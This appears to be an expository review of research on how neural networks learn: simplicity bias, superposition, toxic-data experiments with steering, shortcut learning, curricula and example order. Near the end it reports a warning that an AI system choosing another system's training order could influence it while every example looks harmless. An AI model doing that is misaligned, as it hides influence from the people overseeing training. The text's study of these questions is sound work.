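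The transformer first learned base rates from the relation alone, for example that "grow" follows "can" much more often than "sing" does. Then it began to use the name of the living thing. It separated plants from animals first, then made the splits within them, and told one tree from the other last. As the formula predicts, patterns with larger singular values rose more steeply and reached half strength sooner. The transformer also over-generalised. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves, but the predicted probability of "leaves" after "pine has" rose before it fell.

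These results are encouraging because the transformer differs from the linear network in several ways, including its loss function and number of weight matrices. But singular values don't fully explain the order in which it learned. The transformer learned base rates first partly because information about the relation passed through only two weight matrices, while information about the living thing passed through four. The task also didn't require selective attention. Each sentence contained just one living thing, so the model never had to learn which earlier word was relevant, and its attention stayed evenly divided throughout. Jones and McClelland point out that larger models depend on selective attention, which their experiment doesn't explain.

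The similarities among the model's internal representations of the eight living things correlated at 0.73, on average, with those in ten large pretrained models. This suggests that the large models arrive at a similar structure, but not that they build it in the same order.

### Simple statistics first

Other research also finds that networks start simple, but defines simplicity by the statistics a network uses. An average or a correlation between two pixels is simpler than a relation among many pixels. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the distributional simplicity bias, the hypothesis that networks learn to use simple statistics first.

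In one experiment, researchers edited images so that the values of each pixel followed the distribution for a different class. A dog edited to match goldfish still looks like a dog, but with redder fur. From about training step 16 to step 4,096, the classifiers tended to assign edited images to the class that had supplied the pixel values, and the effect peaked around step 512. Later in training, they depended more on complex statistics, such as those that define shapes, and the edits affected their classifications less.

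Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences play the same role for text as averages and correlations do for images. They tested Pythia models on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of pairs. Over training, the models' predictions on this text improved, got worse, then improved again. The later improvement probably happened because the models had learned to pick up the artificial text's statistics as they read it.

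The distinctions that are simplest to detect are often broad, but not always. The word "perjury" marks a narrow kind of lie, and a model can recognise it from a single token. Whether a lie protects or humiliates someone is a broader distinction, but it may depend on a combination of words. If the distributional simplicity bias holds for moral text, a model should learn distinctions marked by single words, even if they are narrower, before those that depend on context.

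### Do large models learn skills in a fixed order?

Liu, Sun and colleagues (*What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, 2026) looked for a stable order of learning in full-sized language models. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that skills emerge during pretraining in a similar order across models, with simple skills before the combinations that depend on them. They tested models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80%.

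The models learned the skills in quite similar orders. The average rank correlation across 45 pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early, followed by changes of case, word forms, translation, and then many harder tasks. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and Crystal, had orders that correlated at 0.87, even though one was trained mostly on ordinary language and the other on much more code. Within this range, at least, large changes in the data mixture had little effect on the order in which models learned these skills.

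The evidence that composite skills follow their components is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than the tasks it combined. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. Some of the order is also unsurprising. Writing "RUNNING" in answer to "run" requires the right word form and the right case, so a model that consistently fails at either will fail at the combination. The exceptions suggest that models sometimes solve a composite task without the steps people would use, or that the test of the simple task was harder for some other reason.

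The agreement also depends on how we define emergence. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as emerging once a model reached 80% of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.50. They argue that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach 80% of a poor final score very early. The objection is reasonable, but a fixed threshold partly ranks tasks by difficulty. They also put every task that a model never mastered in joint last place, so failures shared by two models counted as agreement about order. The results support a shared order in which skills become usable, but they are much weaker evidence that the underlying learning curves have the same timing.

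Liu and colleagues also found a link between this sequence and the models' representations. For each task, they averaged a model's activations when it answered correctly. They then predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages, without using the composite task's own scores. The predictions accounted for about 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. Using only simple tasks to make the predictions increased the error in every model, so composite tasks shared something that their components didn't capture.

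None of this directly tests the singular-value theory. Nobody has measured the singular values of a web-sized corpus for these skills and shown that they predict the order in which models learn them. A fixed order would also fit several other explanations, including that some skills help predict ordinary text more often than others.

### Where the linear theory stops applying

The theory's formula assumes that a network learns from scratch, with small, roughly balanced starting weights, a low learning rate and uncorrelated inputs. Saxe and colleagues warn that the dynamics can be very different if the network already contains substantial knowledge. Post-training therefore falls outside the theory, because it starts with a network already trained on a huge amount of text. Even pretraining departs from the theory's assumptions, because words are strongly correlated and some are vastly more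 common than others.

A linear network also can't make the effect of one input depend on another. If it receives one input for a lie and another for a protective motive, it can add their effects, but it can't learn that the motive matters for lies and makes no difference to an unrelated act. Much of moral judgment depends on context in this way. Saxe and colleagues list such context-dependent computation among the things their model leaves out.

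Some of the theory extends to networks with threshold functions. When c and d are both zero in the four-act network, the slope is zero although the error is large. This is a saddle point, since the loss can still fall in some directions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general account in which training moves from one saddle point to the next and the solution becomes more complex each time. The account includes convolutional and attention-based networks, and treats a solution as simple if it needs few units or attention heads. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result for the first such step. If a deep network with thresholds starts from small weights, a single pattern tends to dominate the weights of its deeper layers as the network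 leaves its starting point.

The link to realistic transformers is still incomplete, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). It also describes experiments in which gradual changes in many attention heads together produced a sudden jump in performance. A sharp rise in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that one pattern has just passed through the steep part of its learning curve.

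The order can change with the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight updates. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, an optimiser that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used. A simplified version of Muon makes every pattern grow at the same speed. In the four-act network, the fine patterns would then finish first because they have less far to grow, and the broad one would take about 1.6 times as long. Ordinary gradient descent on the same data learns the broad pattern first.

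The difference also affected what networks ended up representing. In one experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. When the pixel and the digit's shape conflicted, a network trained with ordinary gradient descent mostly followed the shape by the end of training, while one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. In another experiment, networks had to learn one rule that connected seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output, but saw only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. Ordinary gradient descent learned the shared rule and got the unseen pairings right, while simplified Muon memorised the pairings it had seen. Gradual learning isn't always better, though. When the researchers made the misleading pixel brighter, it became the stronger pattern, and Muon did better at recognising the digits without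 it.

The theory predicts fine distinctions only if the task requires them. The four-act network has to predict all five properties, so it can't reduce its error to zero without separating lying from stealing. Image classifiers can often do their task with one simple feature. In the experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), several features each predicted the label perfectly, and the networks used only the simplest one. Scrambling all the complex features left their performance unchanged. A network trained only to label acts as harmful or helpful could also stop at the broad distinction, because separating lying from stealing wouldn't reduce its loss.

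## How do the amount and variety of examples change what is represented?

A layer with M activations can represent at most M features as directions at right angles to each other, just as a plane can have only two such directions. If the layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. How much a feature overlaps with others depends partly on how often it appears in the training data.

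### Why rare features overlap most

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible example, with two features and one activation. Each feature is present in a fraction p of the inputs, independently of the other. The network adds 1 to the activation for the first feature and subtracts 1 for the second. A later layer with a threshold can then treat positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and it detects neither. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². If the network used the activation only for the first feature, the error would be p. With p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 if the features share the activation and 0.1 if they don't. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, but this advantage depends on the threshold, because a purely linear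 readout could explain at most half the variation in either feature, however rare they were.

The same reasoning explains why rare features overlap most. Suppose the directions for two features have a cosine of 0.5. Whenever one feature is present, the reading of the other is off by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. If the features appear in fractions p₁ and p₂ of inputs and rarely appear together, the overlap adds about (p₁ + p₂) × 0.25 to the average squared error. This is 0.05 if each feature appears in 10% of inputs, 0.0275 if one of them appears in only 1%, and 0.005 if both do. Separating common features therefore lowers the loss more than separating rare ones.

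In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that a feature's frequency affected how a small network represented it. The network had five features and two dimensions. When each feature was active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent pushed the other four away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

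Which features appear together also matters. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues used three pairs of features, with the two in each pair always appearing together. When the features were rare, the network represented all six in separate directions. As the features became more common, the network merged each pair into a single direction. If a corpus mentioned cruelty only alongside dishonesty, a network with more features than dimensions might likewise represent a mixture of the two.

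The evidence from large models is less direct. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a bigger toy model, in which frequent features were nearly at right angles and rare ones overlapped more. They then examined four families of open language models, treating each token as a feature. The average squared overlap between token directions in the output layer was roughly inversely proportional to the layer's width, as the toy model predicted. But tokens are not concepts, and this result doesn't show that rare moral concepts overlap more than common ones.

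A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is weaker evidence of overlapping features than it seems. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions each line up with one neuron, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions still don't overlap. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features that researchers extract with separate networks, which adds to the evidence that neurons are less mixed than once believed.

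### A measure of entanglement

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a feature direction of length 1, so the product is the cosine between two directions. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The definition leaves out the cosine's sign because changing activations along one direction also changes a feature that points the opposite way. In the two-unit story network, taking and permission each have an entanglement of 0.28.

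With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the squared cosines between different features add up to at least N(N − M)/M, counting each pair twice. Dividing by the N(N − 1) terms in that sum gives the smallest possible average. The largest overlap can't be below the average, so

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44) ≈ 0.43. The bound applies only to the worst pair, so one feature could still have an entanglement of 0 if it had a dimension to itself and the other eleven shared the remaining three. The 12 directions can't reach the bound, because that would require equal spacing, which Liu, Liu and Gore note is possible only if N is at most M(M + 1)/2, which is 10 here.

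### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues ran an experiment with these 12 features and 4 dimensions. They generated sequences from three Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The chains used the same four symbols but followed different rules, and each combination of chain and current symbol counted as a feature. The researchers then trained small transformers with four activations per layer, varying how much data one of the chains contributed. They repeated the training ten times for each mixture and used probes to find the feature directions.

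When the training data had few examples of one chain, that chain's features were more entangled than the others, which averaged about 0.8. As the researchers restored the missing data, the entanglement of that chain's features fell sharply towards that average. Even then, the network's arrangement was far from the most efficient one, so lack of space explains only part of the overlap.

Li and colleagues suspected that models represent toxicity like the scarce chain when developers filter toxic text out of the training data. To test this, they trained versions of OLMo-1B on mixtures of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and text from the anonymous forum 4chan. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs for each mixture.

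Researchers trained a probe on each attention head in each model, using 8,960 short texts that people had rated for toxicity. The probes were more accurate on average in the model whose training data was 25% toxic text than in the one trained without any (p = 0.0002). The difference was small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points), but the model trained on toxic text also had more heads with especially high probe accuracy. Those heads matter most for steering, which changes a model's activations to influence its output.

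However, the probes don't show that toxicity became less entangled with other features. Li and colleagues measured overlap between features only in the toy model, and a property can become easier for a probe to detect without its direction moving away from the others. They also added toxic text while keeping the amount of clean text constant, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. Adding the same amount of harmless forum text instead would have shown how much of the gain came from toxicity and how much from extra or more varied text.

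The effect on steering was much larger. The researchers selected the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity as the model generated text. An automated tool rated the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text, using prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups. The loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss indicates damage to its general ability.

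| Treatment | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
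| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but under every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Comparing the two at the same steering strength is a little misleading, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model. The fairest comparison is between weak steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, and here the 4chan model produced less toxic text at a lower loss. On a second set of prompts, weak steering of the 10% model roughly matched medium steering of the clean one in toxicity (20.09 against 20.41), again at a lower loss.

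Steered models were least toxic with 10% 4chan text. Beyond that they became more toxic, although they remained less toxic than the steered clean model. Models fine-tuned on preferred answers showed a similar pattern, with their lowest ToxiGen score at 15%. Li and colleagues don't explain why toxicity rose again. Perhaps the toxicity direction stops becoming clearer at some point while the model's tendency to write toxic text keeps growing.

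These experiments used one small model size and one source of toxic text. Posts on 4chan differ from ordinary web pages in slang, length and subject as well as in toxicity, so another source might have a different best proportion, or none. With strong steering, deliberate attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests for the 10% model and 46% for the clean one, a difference that could plausibly be chance. The results are a good reason to test filtering instead of assuming that it helps, but they don't show whether developers should filter other kinds of text, such as descriptions of AI systems behaving badly.

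### How often is often enough?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a frequency at which linear structure appears. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they estimated a single linear formula that approximates how the model gets from the subject to the answer:

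o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the list of activations for the subject (say, Miles Davis) in a middle layer, and o is the list in the last layer from which the model produces the answer (trumpet). The matrix W and the constants b are the same for every musician. This linear structure differs from a feature direction because it connects two sets of activations. To test the formula, the researchers used it to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The share of edits that worked is the relation's causality score.

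Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject appeared in the same sequence as its answer in about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data. The average count for a relation correlated with its causality score at 0.82, more strongly than the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59).

Causality scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this was true at checkpoints from 41 billion tokens to the end of training. Relations that were common enough usually had linear structure early, so the count seems to matter more than the stage of training.

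A model can know facts that appear less often than these thresholds. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples. The causality score was only 44%, so the model apparently recalled these facts in a way that a single linear formula doesn't capture.

This evidence is also correlational. Countries appear in more varied contexts than stars, so variety might contribute to the effect as well as frequency. Changing how often a relation appears and then retraining would separate the two. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for later work, so we can't infer from their thresholds how many examples of betrayal or unfairness a model needs.

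### What a narrow sample lets a network ignore

Even thousands of examples can teach a network the wrong distinction if they are too similar. Suppose 1,000 stories contain 500 thefts and 500 loans, and 95% of the thefts happen at night while 95% of the loans happen by day. A network that uses only the time of day to tell them apart classifies 950 stories correctly. After it has learned this rule, most of its remaining error comes from the other 50 stories, and it can reduce that error either by learning to use whether the owner gave permission or by memorising the exceptions. Without any exceptions, the time rule would fit the data perfectly, and the network might never learn about permission.

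A rule of this kind is a shortcut. It relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a classic case in which networks learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Networks' bias towards simple patterns often makes this problem worse by preventing them from learning other features.

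Networks are more likely to learn some shortcuts than others. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and found that the networks tended to use colour rather than orientation. With photographs of faces, they relied more readily on ethnicity than on age. A network trained on crime reports that over-represented one ethnic group could therefore learn to associate wrongdoing with the group rather than the act. The philosopher Paul Churchland has raised a similar concern about people whose moral experience is skewed.

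Changing a network often doesn't reduce its bias towards simple features. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and the networks used the digit and ignored the photograph. Different architectures, training settings and random starting weights did not affect this bias, although the experiments with Muon suggest that the choice of optimiser can.

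Changing the proportions of the training data can make a network less dependent on shortcuts. Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that a network's outputs early in training can separate examples by their spurious features. Their method uses those outputs to find under-represented groups, then samples them more often. It improved accuracy on the group where the network did worst by up to 21.1% over the best existing methods. Because the method changed only how often each example was sampled, this is good evidence that data composition affects whether a network depends on a shortcut. Most of this research concerns images, though, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls for methods that work in other domains.

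### From memorised cases to a general rule

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variety a network needs in training before it can handle new cases. They gave transformers sequences of up to 16 examples, each with a list of eight numbers and a result. A hidden rule (a set of eight weights) produced all the results in a sequence, with some random noise. The model had to work out the rule from the earlier examples and predict the next result. To separate the effect of variety from that of amount, the researchers varied the number of different rules in training while keeping the total number of sequences fixed.

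One way to do this task is to memorise the training rules and pick whichever fits the examples best. The other is to estimate the rule from scratch. In a simplified version with one weight, suppose the training rules are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and a new sequence turns 1 into 5. For an input of 2, the memorising method would choose "multiply by 3" and predict 6, while the estimating method would predict close to 10.

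With up to about 64 rules, the transformers performed like the memorising method, doing very well on the training rules and badly on new ones. As the number of rules increased, they did better on new ones than memorisation allows. Raventós and colleagues then gave the models more sequences for each rule and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. The extra data made the models' predictions more like those of the memorising method below this threshold, and more like those of the general method above it.

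The result is surprising because memorising a finite set of training rules always gives the lowest possible training loss. Above the threshold, the transformers succeeded on new rules partly because they didn't fully minimise that loss. In smaller transformers trained on 1,024 rules or fewer, predictions first approached the general method during training and later moved away from it.

The threshold itself can't be applied to language, since it changes even within this artificial task. It rose when the rules had more weights and when the network had more or wider layers. It fell with stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. But if moral learning works at all similarly, repeating the same few dilemmas would be a poor substitute for new ones, and could even make a model rely more on the cases it has seen.

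Model size seems to have opposite effects on the two kinds of threshold. The larger OLMo model needed fewer co-occurrences than the smaller one to form a linear structure, while larger transformers needed more rules before they generalised. The tasks are very different, but the findings are compatible, because a larger network may represent a distinction after fewer examples and still need a greater variety of them before it applies the distinction to unfamiliar cases.

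## Does the order of examples matter?

Developers usually shuffle training data, and networks trained this way still tend to learn simple, broad distinctions first. A deliberate order might add nothing, or it might change which features dominate a network's representations, or even determine whether the network learns a task at all. The dispute goes back to *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993), which describes a network that could learn a small grammar only if it began with simple sentences or a short memory.

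### Starting small

Elman used a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. With each new word, it receives a copy of its previous activations, which is its only memory of the sentence so far. The network had to predict the next word in an artificial language where verbs agreed with their subjects, some verbs needed an object, and relative clauses could separate a subject from its verb. In "boys who chase dogs see girls", for example, "see" has to agree with "boys", not with the nearer noun "dogs".

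When the network was trained on the full language from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. Elman then split the training into five phases with 10,000 new sentences each. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero in the first phase to 100% in the last, in steps of 25 percentage points. With this training, the network learned the grammar and could handle new sentences. The average cosine between its predicted probabilities and the correct ones was 0.852, where 1 would be perfect.

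Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so in a second experiment Elman kept the full language and restricted the network instead. He wiped its memory after every three or four words, then lengthened the interval in stages until the memory was unrestricted. The first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network ended up just as good.

Elman argues that both restrictions initially hide long-distance relationships. The remaining variation is mainly in word class, number and verb type, so the network learns to represent those properties. These representations then limit the solutions it can reach when it later has to learn relative clauses. The successful network's activations separated the properties clearly, while the failed network's were noisier and less organised.

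Other researchers could not reproduce the finding that networks need to start small. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained 240 networks on six versions of a similar language. Half the networks started with simple sentences and half with the final mixture, in which 75% of sentences were complex. The networks that started with simple sentences did worse overall and did not outperform the others in any version. Starting simple was especially harmful in the version most like Elman's, which had rules of grammar but no restrictions on meaning (in the others, for instance, only dogs could bark). Their longer article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), also found no need to start small.

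The 1997 comparison used only the best 16 of 20 networks in each condition, so it is better evidence of what training can achieve than of how often training fails. But it shows that networks of this kind can learn such a language without a curriculum. Rohde and Plaut argue that the networks learn simple regularities before complex ones anyway, which fits the theory of progressive differentiation.

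The two sides also used different settings. Elman's starting weights were within 0.001 of zero, while Rohde and Plaut used starting weights between -1 and 1, a much lower learning rate and a different loss function. Weights near zero put a network close to a saddle point, which may be why Elman's network got stuck on the full language. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Elman reports the same failure with several ranges of starting weights and learning rates.

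### Easy examples first

Curricula became popular in machine learning after a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which included the shapes experiment mentioned earlier. They found that training on easy examples first could speed up learning and improve accuracy on new examples. They compared this to solving a smoothed version of a problem and then gradually restoring the detail. They suggested that the early phase moves the weights into a region from which gradient descent can find a good solution.

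Ordering the examples often brings only a small benefit. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) describes thousands of ordering experiments that Wu and colleagues published in 2021. They found that curricula brought only marginal gains on clean data when the networks trained to convergence, and they attributed most of those gains to the changing size of the dataset.

A curriculum can also do harm if it leaves out something essential. Elman's example is a network that must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the trainer withholds the case with both inputs on until late in training, the network usually learns to output 1 when at least one input is on, which fits the other three cases. It then can't adjust when the trainer adds the missing case.

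One possible reason is that a unit becomes hard to change once its activation is close to 0 or 1. The networks in this example used an S-shaped threshold, whose slope at activation a is a(1 − a). The slope is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. Gradient descent multiplies the error by this slope, so the same error changes the weights about 1/25 as much at 0.99 as at 0.5.

Research on critical learning periods has found that early training data can do lasting damage in larger networks. In animals and people, poor vision early in life can leave deficits that persist after the eye recovers. Alessandro Achille and colleagues looked for a similar effect in image classifiers by training them on blurred pictures and then switching to sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the classifiers never reached normal accuracy, however much they trained on sharp pictures afterwards.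 Upside-down pictures caused no such deficit, so the damage seems to come from missing detail and not just from an unusual start.

Yet infants also begin with blurred, almost colourless vision, which sharpens over several months. Kravchenko (2024), in *Endogenous and Exogenous Factors Shaping Visual Development in Early Infancy*, suggests that this change may help create robust concepts, and that machine learning could benefit from better-designed curricula. The two ideas are compatible if a brief restriction helps but one that continues after the network can no longer adjust easily does harm.

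### What comes first takes up more of the representation

The order of examples can affect a network in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to identify several independent features of the same input, with a separate output for each. The task didn't favour any feature, since it required all of them equally. The researchers then measured how much of a network's activity each feature accounted for.

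In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which the network can't compute from any one of them alone. After training, the network output both features with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

To measure the strength of each feature, Lampinen and colleagues did roughly the reverse of probing. They used a feature's value to predict the activations:

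R² = 1 − (average squared prediction error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

An R² of 0.9 means the feature explains 90% of the variation in the layer's activity. Suppose an easy feature moves the layer's activity 4 units in either direction, and a hard feature moves it 1 unit in either direction at right angles to the first. Their variances are 16 and 1, so the easy feature explains 16/17, or about 94%, of the variation and the hard feature explains the remaining 6%. Without noise, a linear probe could still read both features perfectly.

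The trained networks had the same kind of imbalance. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained far more of the variation than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving on the hard feature. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters defined entirely by the easy feature, so it didn't reveal the hard feature, which was half of what the network computed.

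The networks also learned the easy feature first, so to separate difficulty from order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on only the hard feature until they had learned it. When the researchers then added the easy feature, the gap was smaller but the easy feature still dominated, so order explained part of the imbalance.

Most of the remaining gap arose because a hard feature can be computed in many ways. A network might represent various combinations of the four inputs while devoting little of its activity to the final answer. Counting activity related to any pattern of those inputs eliminated the gap in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but the gap remained large in networks that had learned both features together.

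Features present in only 10% of the examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features get more weight updates and so are learned earlier. But some of the difference in variation follows from the measure itself. If a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs and always shifts the activations by the same amount, its variance is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one, so the common feature would explain more variation even if both shifted the activations equally.

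The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Convolutional image classifiers favoured colour, the easiest feature. Residual networks, which add connections that skip layers, also learned colour first but ended up favouring shape. Training with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units, produced a slight bias towards hard features by the end. Transformers represented features more strongly when they had to output them earlier. All these networks were small and trained on artificial data, so we can't assume that whatever a large language model learns first will dominate its activity.

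The imbalance can still affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. If post-training works similarly, and two moral distinctions fit the same examples, a model could learn to rely on the one it represented more strongly after pretraining.

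The imbalance also complicates measurements of moral representations. In one of the networks, reversing the answer took a smaller push for the hard feature than for the easy one. A distinction learned late could therefore have a low critical noise even though the network computes it perfectly. Comparisons between networks can also mislead, because two networks that computed the same pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

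### Forgetting and recency

Early examples can also lose their influence. Elman points out that a network doesn't store its training examples. Each one only changes the weights, and later examples can undo those changes.

The one-unit story network illustrates this. Suppose it has learned that an apology follows any taking, so its weights are 1 for taking and 0 for permission. It is then trained on a loan with no apology, for which it predicts 1 instead of 0. With a learning rate of 0.25, both weights drop by 0.5. The new weights of 0.5 and −0.5 give the right answer for loans, but the prediction for a theft has fallen from 1 to 0.5, even though the network has seen no theft without an apology. More loans of the same kind would leave that prediction at 0.5, but mixing in thefts would correct it.

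The most recent examples also count most. For example, the unit might train on ten thefts, of which five lead to an apology and five don't. At this learning rate, each story moves the taking weight halfway to the right answer. The unit's prediction starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.03 if the apologies come first, or 0.97 if they come last. With a learning rate of 0.005, the two orders give 0.499 and 0.501. A low learning rate makes the network average over many examples, so their order matters less.

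Shuffling protects against both problems because no kind of example is absent for long. A curriculum can do the same by keeping some earlier material in each new phase, as Elman's did until the final phase.

### How order enters the gradient

LeDoux analyses the effect of order one step at a time. Suppose a network trains on example A and then on example B. The step on A has moved the weights, so the gradient for B is no longer what it would have been:

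gradient for B after A ≈ ∇L_B − ε H_B ∇L_A

The first term is the gradient for B at the original weights. The second term depends on the preceding example, A, because it contains A's gradient, along with the learning rate ε and the Hessian H_B, which describes the curvature of B's loss.

In the story network, the gradients at the original starting weights were (−1, 0) for a theft and (1.5, 1.5) for a loan. If the theft comes first, the second term adds (0.5, 0.5) to the loan's gradient, which becomes (2, 2). If the loan comes first, the second term adds (−0.75, 0) to the theft's gradient, which becomes (−1.75, 0). These changes are why the two orders led to different weights in the original example.

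When the examples are shuffled, these extra terms point in varying directions and largely cancel. For example, 10,000 terms of length 1 in random directions would add up to a length of only about 100, compared with 10,000 if an order made them all point the same way. LeDoux therefore calls order an information channel, which normally carries noise but could carry a signal.

To test this, LeDoux trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 9,973, meaning that the count returns to zero after 9,972, like the hours on a clock. The training set had 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all possible ones. Four networks saw the same pairs equally often in each pass, but in different orders:

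| Order of the pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Grouped by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random order, same every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| New random order every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer, same every pass | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

The order also affected the network's internal representation. Networks often solve this kind of task by representing numbers as waves around a circle. In the network trained with groups based on 99, the strongest wave repeated 101 times around the circle, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number. This wave was the strongest by the third pass, and it appeared in all six runs with different starting weights and training pairs. No single pair contained information about 99, so the network could only have learned it from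 how the pairs were arranged.

It is unclear how much of this applies to other tasks. LeDoux acknowledges that almost any fixed order contains wave patterns that happen to be useful for modular addition. The fixed orders also kept the same 256 pairs together in every batch (the set of examples behind a single weight update), so some of the effect may come from grouping rather than sequence. The advantage was much smaller when data were plentiful: with a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs, reshuffled networks also learned the task, and the better fixed order needed only 9% to 32% fewer passes.

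LeDoux also estimated that 83% to 89% of the gradient over a pass depended on the order of examples, including when they were reshuffled. The estimate compares each pass with the average of only three shuffled passes, which leaves some noise, so the true share is probably lower. The share was similar for networks that learned the task and networks that didn't, so it is weak evidence of whether an order is useful.

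If the mechanism does work in large models, inspecting training examples one by one won't reveal everything a model can learn from them. LeDoux warns that an AI system that chooses the order of another system's training examples could influence that system even if every example looks harmless. But the fixed orders worked by repeating the same sequence hundreds of times, while language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times.

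### People gain more from a good order

Experiments with people have found larger benefits from starting small. The Leiden Psychology Blog's *How difficult is it to explain language learning* describes a study in which hundreds of Dutch and American participants spent about an hour learning miniature languages. Those who saw sentences in order of increasing complexity learned the grammar, but those who saw the same sentences in random order didn't. Related experiments suggest the order has to follow grammatical structure, because arranging sentences by length alone worked less well.

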